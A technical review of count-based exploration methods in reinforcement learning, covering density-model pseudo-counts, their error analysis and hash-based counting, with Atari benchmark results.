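The constant learning rate had an unplanned benefit for exploration. Because the network always adjusts to the latest frames, the agent keeps receiving a small bonus for sudden changes of scene, such as entering another room in Montezuma's Revenge, however often they happen. The agent learned to return to such places, and regularly revisited one side of a room with a torch although it earned no points there. However, the constant adjustment also means that the bonus partly measures how long ago the agent last saw something.

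Raising the factor from 0.1 to 1 or 10 led some runs to record peak scores, including 6,600 on Montezuma's Revenge and 39,000 on Private Eye, but could make training unstable. DQN clips its total reward at 1, so a very large bonus becomes nearly the same everywhere and no longer guides the agent.

### Why the mixed Monte Carlo update mattered

DQN needed both the exploration bonus and the mixed Monte Carlo update on the hardest games. Ostrovski and colleagues attribute this to short-lived bonuses and sparse game rewards. The Monte Carlo return carries bonuses and game rewards directly back to the decisions that led to them.

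Results from a second agent, Reactor, give some support to this explanation. Reactor learns from sequences of many steps using an algorithm called Retrace, which gives little weight to sequences that the current policy would be unlikely to produce. The PixelCNN bonus improved Reactor on a large share of the 57 games, even though the researchers computed it on only a quarter of the steps to save time. However, Reactor could not make full use of the bonus on the hard games with sparse rewards. The researchers suspect this is because Retrace gives little weight to the lucky sequences that reach a distant reward.

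The Monte Carlo return in the mixed update depends on the actions the agent took at the time, including its mistakes, so it adds noise and can keep the agent from reaching the best policy.

### Counting features instead of pixels

CTS and PixelCNN both model the whole image, although much of it may be irrelevant to reward. *Count-Based Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (Martin, Narayanan et al., 2017) instead counts the features that the agent already uses to estimate values. The agent computes each Q-value as a weighted sum of fixed features (linear function approximation). These features, called Blob-PROST, are binary and record where patches of each colour lie on the screen and how pairs of patches are positioned relative to each other.

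The density model treats the features as independent. If feature i has had its present value in N_i of the t frames so far, the model gives that value a probability of

(N_i + 1/2) / (t + 1)

and multiplies these probabilities together to get the density of the whole state. The added half keeps a new value from having probability zero. The usual pseudo-count formula then turns the density into a count.

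Martin and colleagues give an example with three features, in which the agent has seen (0, 1, 0) three times. The unseen combination (1, 1, 0) has a density of 0.096, and (1, 0, 1), which differs from (0, 1, 0) in every feature, has a density of 0.002. Extending their example to pseudo-counts gives 0.49 for (1, 1, 0), 0.08 for (1, 0, 1) and 3.07 for (0, 1, 0), which is close to its true count of 3.

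After many frames, the prediction gain of such a model is roughly the sum of 1/N_i − 1/t over all features. A value that has been present in every frame adds nothing, and one that has occurred ten times adds about 0.1. A state with one feature value that has occurred ten times has a pseudo-count of about 10 if its other values are always present. With five such values, the pseudo-count falls below 2, although each has still occurred ten times. A state can therefore look new just because it combines several moderately rare features.

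Martin and colleagues also proved a bound that relates the naive pseudo-count (density times t) to similarity when plain frequencies are used as probabilities. They define the similarity of two states as the fraction of features on which the states agree. A state's naive count is at most the sum of its similarities to all past states, so a state unlike anything in the agent's history must have a low count. But a state similar to past ones can also have a low naive count. For example, if a state has 1,000 features and each had the same value in 99 per cent of 1,000 past frames, the bound is 990, but the naive count is only 0.04 because it multiplies a thousand numbers slightly below 1. The full pseudo-count for the same state is about 99. In the researchers' experiments, too, the full version was usually larger and worked better.

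The bonus was tested on five Atari games against the same agent with ε-greedy exploration. Montezuma's Revenge and Venture had five runs each, and the other three games had two each. Training lasted 100 million frames, or 80 million for Q*bert.

| Game | ε-greedy | Feature-space bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 400 | 2,745 |
| Venture | 0 | 1,169 |
| Frostbite | 1,394 | 2,770 |
| Q*bert | 3,895 | 4,112 |
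| Freeway | 29.9 | 0 |

The two agents differ only in how they explore, so this comparison isolates the effect of exploration better than most comparisons in the field. In Freeway, the agent with the bonus stood still and collected rewards for new arrangements of traffic, because each arrangement switches on many rare features whose contributions add up. Lowering the bonus factor from 0.05 to 0.035 made this agent outperform the ε-greedy one, so the method is sensitive to the bonus factor, which has to be tuned.

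The method is simpler than a pixel model and requires less computation. It needs no separate network, the amount of computation depends only on the number of features that have appeared so far, and the independent factors give reasonable estimates from very little data. It also ties novelty to what matters for value, to the extent that the features capture it. But the features must stay fixed. A deep network's features change as it trains, so earlier counts would refer to outdated features. Martin and colleagues say it is not obvious how to extend their method to such networks.

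### One agent for every bonus

Researchers had tested these bonuses with different agents, training lengths and rules. Taïga and colleagues removed those differences by testing every bonus with the same Rainbow agent for 200 million frames on all 60 games. The games repeated the agent's previous action with probability 0.25. The bonuses were CTS counts, PixelCNN counts, random network distillation (RND), which uses the error in copying a fixed random network, and the intrinsic curiosity module (ICM), which uses the error in predicting the effects of actions. For comparison, they also ran two methods without bonuses, ε-greedy exploration and NoisyNets, which adds learned noise to the network's weights. They tuned every bonus on Montezuma's Revenge.

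| Game | ε-greedy | CTS | PixelCNN | RND | ICM | NoisyNets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 780 | 5,028 | 4,652 | 5,199 | 2,796 | 2,435 |
| Freeway | 33.6 | 33.6 | 33.6 | 33.7 | 33.6 | 33.9 |
| Gravitar | 1,999 | 1,442 | 1,338 | 1,246 | 1,333 | 1,338 |
| Pitfall! | −5 | −7 | −11 | −2 | −36 | −16 |
| Private Eye | 26,039 | 5,277 | 12,211 | 19,422 | 26,364 | 4,340 |
| Solaris | 1,793 | 1,623 | 1,252 | 1,684 | 1,470 | 3,025 |
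| Venture | 1,592 | 1,356 | 1,537 | 1,555 | 1,556 | 1,646 |

The CTS and PixelCNN bonuses raised the score on Montezuma's Revenge about sixfold, but no other score in the table. Some of these averages are very noisy. On Private Eye, for instance, the PixelCNN agent averaged 26,765 after 100 million frames and 12,211 after 200 million.

The same pattern holds across the full set. At 200 million frames, the PixelCNN agent averaged a higher score than the ε-greedy agent in 24 of the 60 games and a lower one in 33. The CTS agent averaged higher than ε-greedy in 18 and lower in 41. PixelCNN still beat CTS in 38 of the 60 games, a much smaller lead than with DQN, where it beat CTS in 52 of 57. Some losses to ε-greedy were large, as on Up and Down, where the ε-greedy agent scored 38,976, the PixelCNN agent 21,800 and the CTS agent 14,959. NoisyNets, which did poorly on Montezuma's Revenge, improved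 most consistently on ε-greedy exploration across all the games.

On Gravitar, Private Eye and Venture, the games used to showcase PixelCNN counts in 2017, Rainbow without a bonus scored higher than DQN had with PixelCNN counts. The protocols differ, so the exact margins mean little. Taïga and colleagues suggest that Rainbow's replay memory may be one reason it gains so little from a bonus. The agent trains more often on surprising experiences, so it can learn from a rare reward without a bonus to lead it back to that reward.

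The benchmark tests bonuses in isolation, which puts some of them at a disadvantage. In the workshop version, Taïga and colleagues note that they left out techniques that had been critical to RND's published results. The benchmark also covers only Atari games and one family of agent. It provides little evidence about problems where even a strong agent almost never finds a reward by chance, such as Montezuma's Revenge, where the counts clearly helped.

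### Density-model counts since 2025

Density-model pseudo-counts are now rare in deep agents, which seems to be due more to their computational demands and inconvenience than to their performance. RND was no better than CTS on Montezuma's Revenge under equal conditions, and *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) notes that PixelCNN counts had outperformed a later counting method, based on successor representations, on tasks that need deep exploration. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018), which introduced RND, already described pseudo-counts as difficult to scale to large numbers of parallel environments. A density model that has to process frames one at a time is hard to use with an agent that plays many copies of a game at once.

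The problem is worse for language models, where a state may be a prompt together with a response. *Online Preference Alignment for Language Models via Count-based Exploration* (2025) rejects density models because training them on such pairs takes a great deal of computation, and because it is hard to measure how much one extra pair changes a large model's probabilities. It instead uses a coin-flip network, which estimates counts by regression on random targets. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *MCTS Is Counting the Wrong Thing*, use the same kind of network to guide a language model's search through lines of reasoning, and likewise cite the computation needed to train a density model and keep it up to date. For agents that choose their own goals, *SUN* (2026) counts how many stored states lie within a fixed distance of each candidate.

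Density-model counts are also no longer a usual baseline. In two Atari studies from 2026, *TopoExplore* compares its method with RND and ICM, and *Value Bonuses using Ensemble Errors for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* compares its method with RND and another bonus, ACB.

One recent exception is *Autonomous Embodied Agents* (2025), a thesis on robots that explore buildings. It rewards actions that greatly change what the robot observes, and scales this reward using pseudo-counts from a small PixelCNN trained from scratch on each observation as it arrives. It also tries a simpler method that divides the environment into a grid and counts visits to each cell.

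The 2016 formula is also used in theoretical work. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) applies it to a toy problem with four possible observations and a table that starts with one imaginary visit to each, so the pseudo-count is the true count plus one. The paper shows that, whatever the agent does, its total bonus grows without limit as the time horizon lengthens, while its average bonus per step falls to zero.

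Density models remain in use, but without the conversion to counts. *Maximum Entropy Behavior Exploration for Sim2Real Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) fits a normalizing flow, a network that can compute exact densities, to the behaviours an agent has achieved and favours those with low density. *Generative OOD-regularized Model-based Policy Optimization* (2026) compares flows, diffusion models and other density models on state-action pairs in offline learning. A density shows where data are relatively sparse, which is enough to choose where to go next, but it does not show how much data there is. In the tabular case, a state with probability 0.001 has one visit after a thousand observations and a thousand after a million. Its density is the same in both cases, but the error in its estimated reward is about 32 times smaller in the second.

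## How density-model errors distort the counts

A pseudo-count is accurate only if the density model's probability for a state matches the state's share of the visits, and each new visit changes that probability by as much as it changes that share. In 2016, Bellemare and colleagues proved a theorem that gives the size of the error when either condition fails.

### The limiting ratio

Let μ(s) = N(s)/n be the share of the n observations so far that fell on state s, and μ′(s) the share after one more visit. The theorem compares these with the model's probabilities ρ(s) and ρ′(s) by means of two ratios:

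r(s) = ρ(s) / μ(s)

v(s) = (ρ′(s) − ρ(s)) / (μ′(s) − μ(s))

The first is the error in the model's probability, and the second is its speed of learning relative to a table's. If both settle down to fixed values as the data grow, and v stays above zero, then

N̂(s) / N(s) → (r(s) / v(s)) × (1 − μ(s)r(s)) / (1 − μ(s))

For a rare state, the last factor is close to 1, so the ratio is roughly r/v. The count therefore doubles if the model's probability is twice what it should be, and halves if the model learns twice as fast as it should.

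Some smoothing does no harm, but only for states that keep a fixed share of the visits, however small. For those states, if a table starts with a few imaginary visits to each state, both r and v tend to 1 and the pseudo-count approaches the true count. Bellemare and colleagues give an example where this fails because the visits to a state grow like log n while the imaginary visits grow like √n. After a million observations, the state could have 14 real visits and a pseudo-count of about 1,000.

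The theorem also assumes that each state's share of the visits converges, which is reasonable for an agent with a fixed policy, but a learning agent keeps changing where it goes. The theorem does not cover states that never occur, although a count matters most for those states.

### Two bits that always agree

Suppose a state has two bits, one for whether a pump is running and one for whether its valve is open. The data contain 500 visits to 00 (pump off, valve shut) and 500 to 11 (pump on, valve open). The bits always match, but the density model treats them as independent.

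Each bit is 0 half the time, so the model gives 00 a probability of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. One more visit to 00 would raise each bit's frequency to 501/1001 and the product to 0.2505. The pseudo-count is therefore

0.25 × 0.7495 / 0.0004998 ≈ 375

The theorem gives the same answer. With μ = 0.5, r = 0.5 and v = 1, the ratio is 0.5 × 0.75/0.5 = 0.75, and 0.75 × 500 = 375.

The arithmetic is the same for the other three states. State 10, in which the pump runs against a shut valve, gets a count of 375 although it has never occurred. An exploring agent would therefore have little reason to try it. A cautious agent that subtracts β/√N̂ would apply a penalty of 0.052β, close to the 0.045β that is correct for a state with 500 real visits. It would treat a combination that might burst the pipe as almost as well documented as normal operation.

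More bits make the distortion worse. With ten bits that always agree, the same model gives each of the 1,024 possible states a count of about 100. That is a fifth of the true count for the two states that occurred, and the other 1,022 should have counts of zero. Rescaling cannot fix this, because visited and unvisited states get the same count.

The feature-space model of Martin and colleagues makes the same independence assumption, and their similarity bound does not prevent the error here. The state 10 matches every past state on one of its two bits, which gives a total similarity of 500. The state 00 matches half the past states completely and the rest not at all, which also gives 500, so the two states are equally familiar by this measure.

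A model that predicted the second bit from the first would avoid the error. CTS similarly predicts each pixel from its neighbours, though it cannot directly link distant parts of the screen. Bellemare and colleagues extend their theorem to such models and use it to explain the low pseudo-counts in the Freeway test, but their extended formula seems to be correct only when the parts are independent. With four equally common two-bit states, a model that multiplies the first bit's frequency by the second bit's frequency given the first reproduces the table exactly, so the ratio must be 1, yet the formula gives 1.5. The proof calculates the change in the second frequency as if all n observations contributed to it, when only those with the same first bit do.

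### Learning at the wrong speed

A model can have the right probabilities and still give the wrong counts. Consider one that keeps a running average for each state. After each observation it multiplies every probability by 1 − a, then adds a to the probability of the state that occurred. The step size a sets how fast it learns. One extra visit to s gives

ρ′ = ρ + a(1 − ρ)

so ρ′ − ρ is a(1 − ρ) and 1 − ρ′ is (1 − a)(1 − ρ). The factor 1 − ρ cancels in the pseudo-count formula, which leaves

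N̂ = ρ(1 − a) / a

With a = 1/(n + 1) the running average is the same as a table, and the formula gives ρn, the true count. With any other step size, the pseudo-count depends on a as much as on the data. Suppose a state makes up 1 per cent of a million visits, and the model has learned this probability correctly:

| Step size after a million visits | Pseudo-count |
|---|---|
| 1/(n + 1), as in a table | 10,000 |
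| n^(−2/3), here 0.0001 | 100 |
| Constant 0.001 | 10 |

With the constant step, the count stays near 10 however long the agent continues. No state can have a count above 999, even if the agent never leaves it. The bonus or penalty for the state in the table is 32 times too large. If the state stopped occurring, its pseudo-count would fall from 10 to below 0.1 within 5,000 steps, although the agent would still have all 10,000 of its records.

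Bellemare and colleagues give the step size n^(−2/3) as an example. Its probabilities converge to the right values, but v grows without limit, so the theorem does not apply. They note that such counts may still be useful, though they are not comparable with real visit counts. At any one time, the counts are all too low by about the same factor, so they rank the states correctly. That factor is about 10 after a thousand observations and 100 after a million, so a bonus scale that suits the start of training will not suit the end. The multiplier that shrinks PixelCNN's prediction gains over time is a makeshift fix for the same problem.

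Counts can also be too high. Programmers often reduce a network's step size towards zero near the end of training. If the running-average model ended with a step size of 10⁻⁷, the state's count would be 100,000, ten times too high. This is a particular risk when the dataset is fixed, since it is natural to train the density model until it stops changing and then compute counts from it.

### Densities depend on units

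A robot's position is a real number, and a model of it gives a density, which is a probability per unit of length. Densities can exceed 1, and their values depend on the unit. Suppose one training step raises the density at some point from 0.5 to 0.6 per metre. The full formula and the approximation based on the prediction gain (PG) then give different results:

| Unit | ρ | ρ′ | ρ(1 − ρ′)/(ρ′ − ρ) | 1/(exp(PG) − 1) |
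|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centimetre | 0.005 | 0.006 | 4.97 | 5 |
| Metre | 0.5 | 0.6 | 2 | 5 |
| Ten metres | 5 | 6 | −25 | 5 |

In continuous problems, ρ′ is a density, but the factor 1 − ρ′ in the pseudo-count formula makes sense only for a probability. The approximation based on prediction gain is safer because it uses only the ratio ρ′/ρ, which stays the same when a change of unit multiplies both densities by the same amount. Bellemare and colleagues left open whether a pseudo-count derived from densities is the right notion of a count in such problems.

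The meaning of a count of 5 depends on how the density model generalises. For example, a simple model might spread each observation evenly over an interval of width w centred on it. Its prediction-gain count at a point is then close to the number of past observations within w/2 on either side, provided these are a small share of the total. Making w ten times larger raises the counts about tenfold where the data are evenly spread.

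*Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2020) shows that a change of units is only the simplest case of a wider problem. Any smooth, reversible relabelling of the data can stretch some regions, which lowers their density, and compress others, which raises it. Suppose x is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so that its density is 1 everywhere. If an engineer records z = x² instead, the density is 5 at x = 0.1 and 0.56 at x = 0.9. Both recordings contain the same information, but a detector that flags low densities would now score the second point as nine times as unusual as the first.

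This happens even if the model's densities are perfect, so more data or a better network cannot help. *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* builds adversarial cases to show how far the effect can go, and argues that anyone using density to detect anomalies should state the assumptions that justify their choice of coordinates.

The argument carries over to pseudo-counts only in part. If a programmer relabels the data under an existing model, the stretching factor at each point is the same before and after the training step, so it cancels in ρ′/ρ and the prediction-gain count doesn't change. But a model trained from scratch on the relabelled data will generalise differently, because the coordinates determine which observations it treats as close together. Suppose there are 10,000 evenly spread observations and the model spreads each over a width of 0.002. If that width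 is measured in x, the counts at x = 0.1 and x = 0.9 are both about 20. If it is measured in z, the counts at the same two points are about 100 and 11, and the ninefold difference returns.

### Unfamiliar images with high likelihood

Density models can also fail badly on data unlike their training data. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained a normalizing flow called Glow on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles. They then measured the likelihood it gave to new CIFAR-10 images and to SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. They report likelihood in bits per dimension, roughly the number of bits needed to encode each colour value, so a lower figure means a higher likelihood.

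| Images | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, used in training | 3.386 |
| CIFAR-10, new | 3.464 |
| SVHN | 2.389 |
| A single flat colour | 0.589 |

Each image has 3,072 colour values, so the gap between new CIFAR-10 images and house numbers comes to about 3,300 bits per image. Although the model was trained on CIFAR-10, on average it gave house numbers a likelihood about 2³³⁰⁰ times that of new CIFAR-10 images. Models trained on clothing images similarly gave higher likelihoods to handwritten digits. PixelCNN and variational autoencoders, another common type of generative model, had the same fault. The gap was present throughout training, and averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained flows left it almost unchanged.

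The effect goes only one way, since a flow trained on house numbers (SVHN) did not prefer CIFAR-10 images. Nalisnick and colleagues attribute this to the variance of the pixel values. The two datasets have similar average pixel values, but SVHN's variance is 11 to 21 per cent lower in each colour channel, so it "sits inside of" CIFAR-10, near the middle of the distribution, where the density is high. When they made images greyer, which lowers the variance, the likelihood rose. Their mathematical analysis is an approximation and covers only a restricted type of flow. The 2021 paper *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* also describes the failure as most common when the new data are "simpler" than the training data.

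Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, offered a broader explanation. The most probable outcome need not be typical. If a coin lands heads 90 per cent of the time, the most likely sequence of 1,000 tosses is all heads, but its probability is only about 10⁻⁴⁶, and almost every real sequence has around 100 tails. They therefore test whether likelihoods are typical of the training data, so an unusually high likelihood also counts as a warning. The test detected the unfamiliar images in several of the difficult cases from 2018, but it does not measure how often an agent has seen something similar.

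A pseudo-count depends on the proportional change in a frame's probability after the model trains on it once more, so a high probability does not by itself produce a high count. But the two can be linked. Suppose frames have 100 pixels, each independently black in 600 of 1,000 frames. A typical frame has 60 black pixels and 40 white ones. A completely black frame has never occurred, yet a model that multiplies the pixel frequencies gives it 11 million times the probability of any one typical frame. Its pseudo-count is 14.5, against 9.5 for the typical frame. Extra training hardly changes a prediction that is already confident, so an image made up of easily predicted pixels gets a higher pseudo-count.

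In this example the error shrinks from a factor of millions to a factor of 1.5. Neural networks may behave differently. For a small training step, the prediction gain is roughly the step size times the squared length of the gradient, which measures how strongly training on the image changes the network's weights. Repeated visits usually shrink the gradient, but a flat, simple image may produce a small gradient from the start and so have a high count with no visits. Nalisnick and colleagues measured likelihoods, not prediction gains, so their results are a reason to test pseudo-counts on unfamiliar images but don't prove that pseudo-counts fail.

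### States that the model cannot tell apart

Ali Taïga and colleagues analysed what these errors do to an exploring agent. They start from a state abstraction, a rule that puts similar states into groups, and compare a group's pseudo-count with the number of visits to the group. Unlike the 2016 theorem, their bound holds at every moment and not only in the limit. If the model's probability for each group stays between a and b times the group's share of visits, and its speed of learning stays between c and d times a table's, then

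(a²/d) N ≤ N̂ ≤ (b²/c) N

The paper gives the limits as a²c and b²d, but its proof supports them only if the ratio of speeds is inverted. If the probabilities and speeds are all within 10 per cent of their correct values, the pseudo-count is between 74 and 134 per cent of the true count.

To keep overcounts from making the agent explore too little, the designer must multiply the bonus by √(b²/c), which is 1.16 in this example. The agent then explores too much elsewhere, and in the worst case the bound on the number of poor steps rises by a factor of 1.83. In practice the designer rarely knows a, b, c and d.

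A density model also creates groups of its own. Ali Taïga and colleagues say that two states belong together if the model always gives them nearly the same probability and changes both by nearly the same amount. One might expect the group's visits to be divided among its members, or each member to have the whole group's count. In fact each member's pseudo-count is higher than the group's. For a group of G states with N visits out of n, spread evenly by the model, it is

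N̂ = N × (1 + (G − 1)(N + 1) / (G(n − N)))

With a group of four states and 1,000 observations, the results are:

| Visits to the group | Pseudo-count of each state |
|---|---|
| 100 | 108 |
| 500 | 876 |
| 900 | 6,982 |

In the last row, each state's pseudo-count is nearly seven times the total number of observations. The pseudo-count formula assumes that further visits could raise a state's probability all the way to 1, but this model always splits the group's probability four ways, so no state can exceed 0.25. As the group takes up more of the data, each state nears that ceiling and its probability almost stops rising, so the formula gives it a high count, as it would for a very familiar state.

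The overcount is small as long as no group dominates. If a group has at most a tenth of the visits, its members' counts are at most 22 per cent above the group's. Ali Taïga and colleagues suggest adding random actions so that the agent does not spend nearly all its time in one group. They also derive a corrected count, which assumes that one visit adds 1 to every state in the group and G to the total. The size of the group is unknown, so the method needs a third probability, ρ″, from a second extra training step on the same state:

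Ñ = 2ρ(ρ″ − ρ′) / (ρ″(ρ′ − ρ) − ρ(ρ″ − ρ′))

For the group with 500 visits, this returns exactly 500, but it requires a second model update at every step. It also recovers the count for the group rather than the individual state, so a state that has never occurred is still credited with its neighbours' visits.

A problem constructed to show the harm from overcounting starts each one-step episode in one of several equivalent states. Going left always gives a reward of 0.001. Going right gives a reward of 100 with a probability of 1 in 10,000 and otherwise nothing. The average reward for going right is therefore ten times as large, but the agent may need thousands of attempts to discover this. If there are ten starting states and the agent tries both actions equally often, each pseudo-count is about 1.9 times the count for the group of equivalent states. The bonus is then 27 per cent too small,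 and the agent may settle for going left before it receives the large reward.

The paper's other test used a grid of nine rooms with a reward in the far corner. One agent used exact counts and the other used pseudo-counts from a model that gave every position in a room the same probability. The exact counts worked in most settings. The pseudo-counts encouraged the agent to enter new rooms but didn't guide it within a room, and the agent failed completely without enough random actions. When this agent succeeded, it collected more reward in the first 10,000 steps than the agent with exact counts, and its results depended less on the size of the bonus. The corrected count made no noticeable difference.

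## Counting by hash codes

A density model groups states implicitly, while a hash function groups them explicitly by giving every state a short code. The agent keeps one counter per code. The counter equals the number of visits to that code, so it does not depend on how fast a model learns or fade with time. As long as the hash function stays fixed, all the error comes from the grouping. One code may cover states that have little in common, or several codes may divide states that are practically the same.

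Tang, Houthooft and colleagues (2016), in *#Exploration*, brought this method to deep reinforcement learning. Their agent collects a batch of experience, computes the code φ(s) of each state and adds 1 to that code's counter n. It then trains on the task's own reward plus a bonus of

β / √n(φ(s))

The bonus has the same form as in MBIE-EB, but it is computed from counts of states instead of state-action pairs. It also takes effect later, because the agent receives no bonus for a state until it has visited that state. The agent must first reach new states through random actions, and the bonus then encourages it to return to them.

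### SimHash

The simplest hash function that Tang and colleagues used is SimHash, which computes

φ(s) = sgn(A g(s))

Here g(s) is the state as a list of D numbers, with or without preprocessing. A is a k × D matrix whose entries the program draws once from a standard normal distribution and then keeps. The function sgn keeps only the sign of each of the k entries of Ag(s), so the code has k bits. Each row of A defines a plane through the origin, and the corresponding bit records which side of that plane the state is on.

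The chance that two states share a code depends only on k and on the angle θ between them, as seen from the origin. Consider the flat surface that contains the origin and both states. A random plane cuts this surface along a line, and every direction of the line is equally likely. The line separates the two states if it falls within the angle between them, which happens with probability θ/π. Each bit therefore agrees with probability 1 − θ/π, and since the rows are independent,

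P(same code) = (1 − θ/π)^k

| Angle between states | k = 16 | k = 32 | k = 64 | k = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1° | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.24 |
| 5° | 0.64 | 0.41 | 0.16 | 0.0007 |
| 30° | 0.05 | 0.003 | 0.00001 | almost 0 |

Using more bits in the hash code reduces overcounting but increases undercounting. Suppose an agent reaches a new state after 100 visits to states 5 degrees away, which are similar enough to count, and 1,000 visits to states 30 degrees away, which are not. With 16 bits, the expected count is 118, but 54 of those visits are to the dissimilar states. With 32 bits, the expected count is 44, including 3 visits to the dissimilar states. With 256 bits, it is 0.07, so the agent treats the state as new.

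These figures are averages over many random matrices, but an agent draws only one. After that, any two states either always share a code or never do, so further visits cannot correct an unlucky draw.

SimHash codes depend only on a state vector's direction, so doubling the vector never changes its code, however many bits are used. Extra bits also add fewer distinct codes when the state has few variables. A 32-bit code has about four billion possible values, but the 32 hyperplanes through the origin that define it can divide a four-dimensional space into at most 9,984 regions.

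The choice of which pixel value counts as zero also affects how likely two frames are to share a code. Suppose two frames of 52 by 52 pixels show a white object of 20 pixels in different places on a mid-grey background. If black is 0 and white is 1, the angle between the frames is 7 degrees, and they have a slightly better than even chance of sharing a 16-bit code. Changing black to −1 makes mid-grey 0, which puts the frames at right angles and reduces the chance to 1 in 65,536.

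These properties make formal guarantees harder to obtain. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning in Discrete-Action Non-Markovian Reward Decision Processes* (2025) treats SimHash codes as states and runs a PAC-MDP algorithm on them. The algorithm's guarantee still holds, with the number of codes replacing the number of states, if rewards and transitions change smoothly and all states with the same code lie close together. The paper acknowledges that SimHash does not ensure the second condition.

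### Choosing the number of bits

Tang and colleagues tried five code lengths on raw pixels in two Atari games. Longer codes give lower counts and therefore larger bonuses. To offset this, they made the bonus coefficient β inversely proportional to the code length k.

| Code length | Frostbite | Venture |
|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 2,869 | 121 |
| 16 bits | 3,326 | 0 |
| 64 bits | 4,029 | 218 |
| 128 bits | 3,932 | 142 |
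| 256 bits | 4,683 | 263 |
| 512 bits | 1,117 | 306 |

"#Exploration: A Study of Count-Based Exploration for Deep Reinforcement Learning" describes 16-bit hash codes as too short to separate states that differ in meaning. At 512 bits, trivial image details made almost every Frostbite frame look new, so the bonus no longer favoured any particular state, and the agent did worse than with no bonus. Venture had its highest score at 512 bits, so the best length may depend on the game.

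A second test on Frostbite used 30 runs per setting and replaced the screen with the 128 bytes of the console's memory. Without a bonus, the agent averaged 397 points. Of 21 combinations of k and β, 19 beat that average, and the best, with k = 256 bits and β = 0.2, averaged 7,849. With β = 1.6, the bonus outweighed the game's own reward and the averages fell to between 374 and 441.

The same test compared counting states with counting state-action pairs. Tang and colleagues saw no significant gain from counting pairs, and suggest that the policy is already random enough to try most actions in a new state. Their figures are less clear-cut. Pairs scored higher in 13 of the 21 combinations, but the best score came from counting states.

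### BASS

Raw pixels are a poor basis for similarity, because two frames can differ in many pixels and still show the same situation. Tang and colleagues therefore also hashed a simplified picture called BASS (Basic Abstraction of the ScreenShots), which they adapted from earlier work on Atari games. It divides the screen into square cells, averages each colour channel within each cell and rounds the average down to one of a few levels. For a cell of C by C pixels and B levels, the value for each channel is

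⌊ (B / (255 C²)) × (sum of the channel's pixel values in the cell) ⌋

where 255 is the brightest value a pixel can have.

#Exploration used BASS with cells 20 pixels wide (C = 20) and 20 brightness levels (B = 20). A white object of 40 pixels on a black background then puts its cell at level 2. The code stays the same while the object moves within the cell and changes when part of it crosses into the next one. A white object of fewer than 20 pixels leaves every cell at level 0, so it has no effect on the code.

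The design relies on Atari objects being large and mostly one colour, and on success depending mainly on their positions. It does not account for what matters in a particular game.

### Learned codes and code drift

The third kind of code comes from an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to reproduce its input after passing it through a narrow layer. Here, the narrow layer has 256 sigmoid units, each outputting a number between 0 and 1. Rounding these numbers to 0 or 1 gives a 256-bit code for the frame.

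Training the network only to reproduce frames would not produce useful codes. If a unit outputs 0.6 for one frame and 0.7 for another, the later layers can use the difference to reconstruct both frames perfectly, yet both values round to 1. Tang and colleagues prevent this by adding random noise between −a and a to each unit's output during training, with a = 0.3. The later layers can then reliably distinguish two outputs only if the outputs differ by more than 2a. When a is above 1/4, that difference is more than half the range from 0 to 1, so one output must lie below 0.5 and the other above it, and they round to different bits.

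A unit that the network does not need may also hover around 0.5, so that its bit flips back and forth as training continues. The training objective therefore includes a penalty for each unit's output b:

min{(1 − b)², b²}

This term is zero when b is 0 or 1 and largest when b is 0.5, so it pushes even an unused unit toward 0 or 1.

SimHash reduces the autoencoder's 256-bit code to 64 bits. The autoencoder needs a long code to reproduce the frame, but a shorter one groups more frames together.

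The autoencoder keeps training on the latest frames while the agent plays, so a frame's code can change and make the counts inaccurate. Suppose an agent has visited a place 500 times under one code, and an update moves that place to an unused code. The next visit earns a bonus of β instead of 0.045β, as if the place were new. The old code still has a count of 500, so if the same update assigns it to an unexplored place, the agent will treat that place as if it had already visited it 500 times.

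Tang and colleagues suggest slower training or a much shorter final code as remedies. They also note that, for frames the autoencoder represents well, units tend to settle near 0 or 1, where training hardly changes them.

Shortening the code to 64 bits does little by itself to stop updates from changing it. Suppose half the bits of a 256-bit code are 1, and an update turns one of them off and another on. The old and new codes are 7 degrees apart, so the 64-bit code stays the same only 7 per cent of the time. A 16-bit code would stay the same about half the time, but it would also merge many more states. Recounting from stored frames after each update would remove the problem, but would require keeping the frames and hashing them all again.

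### The count-min sketch

With long codes, the table of counters can grow very large. A count-min sketch has a fixed size instead. It keeps several arrays of counters, each with a different prime number of entries. A code's position in each array is the remainder when the code is divided by that array's prime. Each visit adds 1 at the code's position in every array, and the program reads the code's count as the smallest value at those positions.

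For example, suppose an agent using arrays of 7 and 11 counters has seen code 17 five times and code 24 twice. Both codes leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 7, so they share a counter in the first array, which stands at 7. They leave remainders of 6 and 2 when divided by 11, so they have separate counters in the second array, which stand at 5 and 2. The smaller of each code's two values is its true count.

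Collisions can only raise a count. Every visit to a code adds 1 to each of its counters, visits to other codes may add more, and nothing subtracts, so even the smallest counter is at least the true number of visits. Any error in the sketch is therefore an overestimate, which harms exploration more than an underestimate would. The same is true when hashed counts are used as penalties in offline learning.

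For l arrays of about p counters each, Tang and colleagues derive the probability that a code the agent has never seen gets a count above zero after N other codes:

(1 − e^(−N/p))^l

*#Exploration: A Study of Count-Based Exploration for Deep Reinforcement Learning* stores its counts in a sketch, made up of six arrays with nearly a million counters each. The sketch overcounts a new code if earlier codes have already incremented all six of its counters. The probability of this is less than one in a million after 100,000 different codes, but 6 per cent after a million and 96 per cent after five million. In the paper's test on Frostbite, a sketch 15 times larger gave almost the same average bonus, as did an ordinary table with a separate count for each code, so overcounts were probably rare there. The ordinary table took 2.7 times as much computation.

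### Results on Atari and in simulated control

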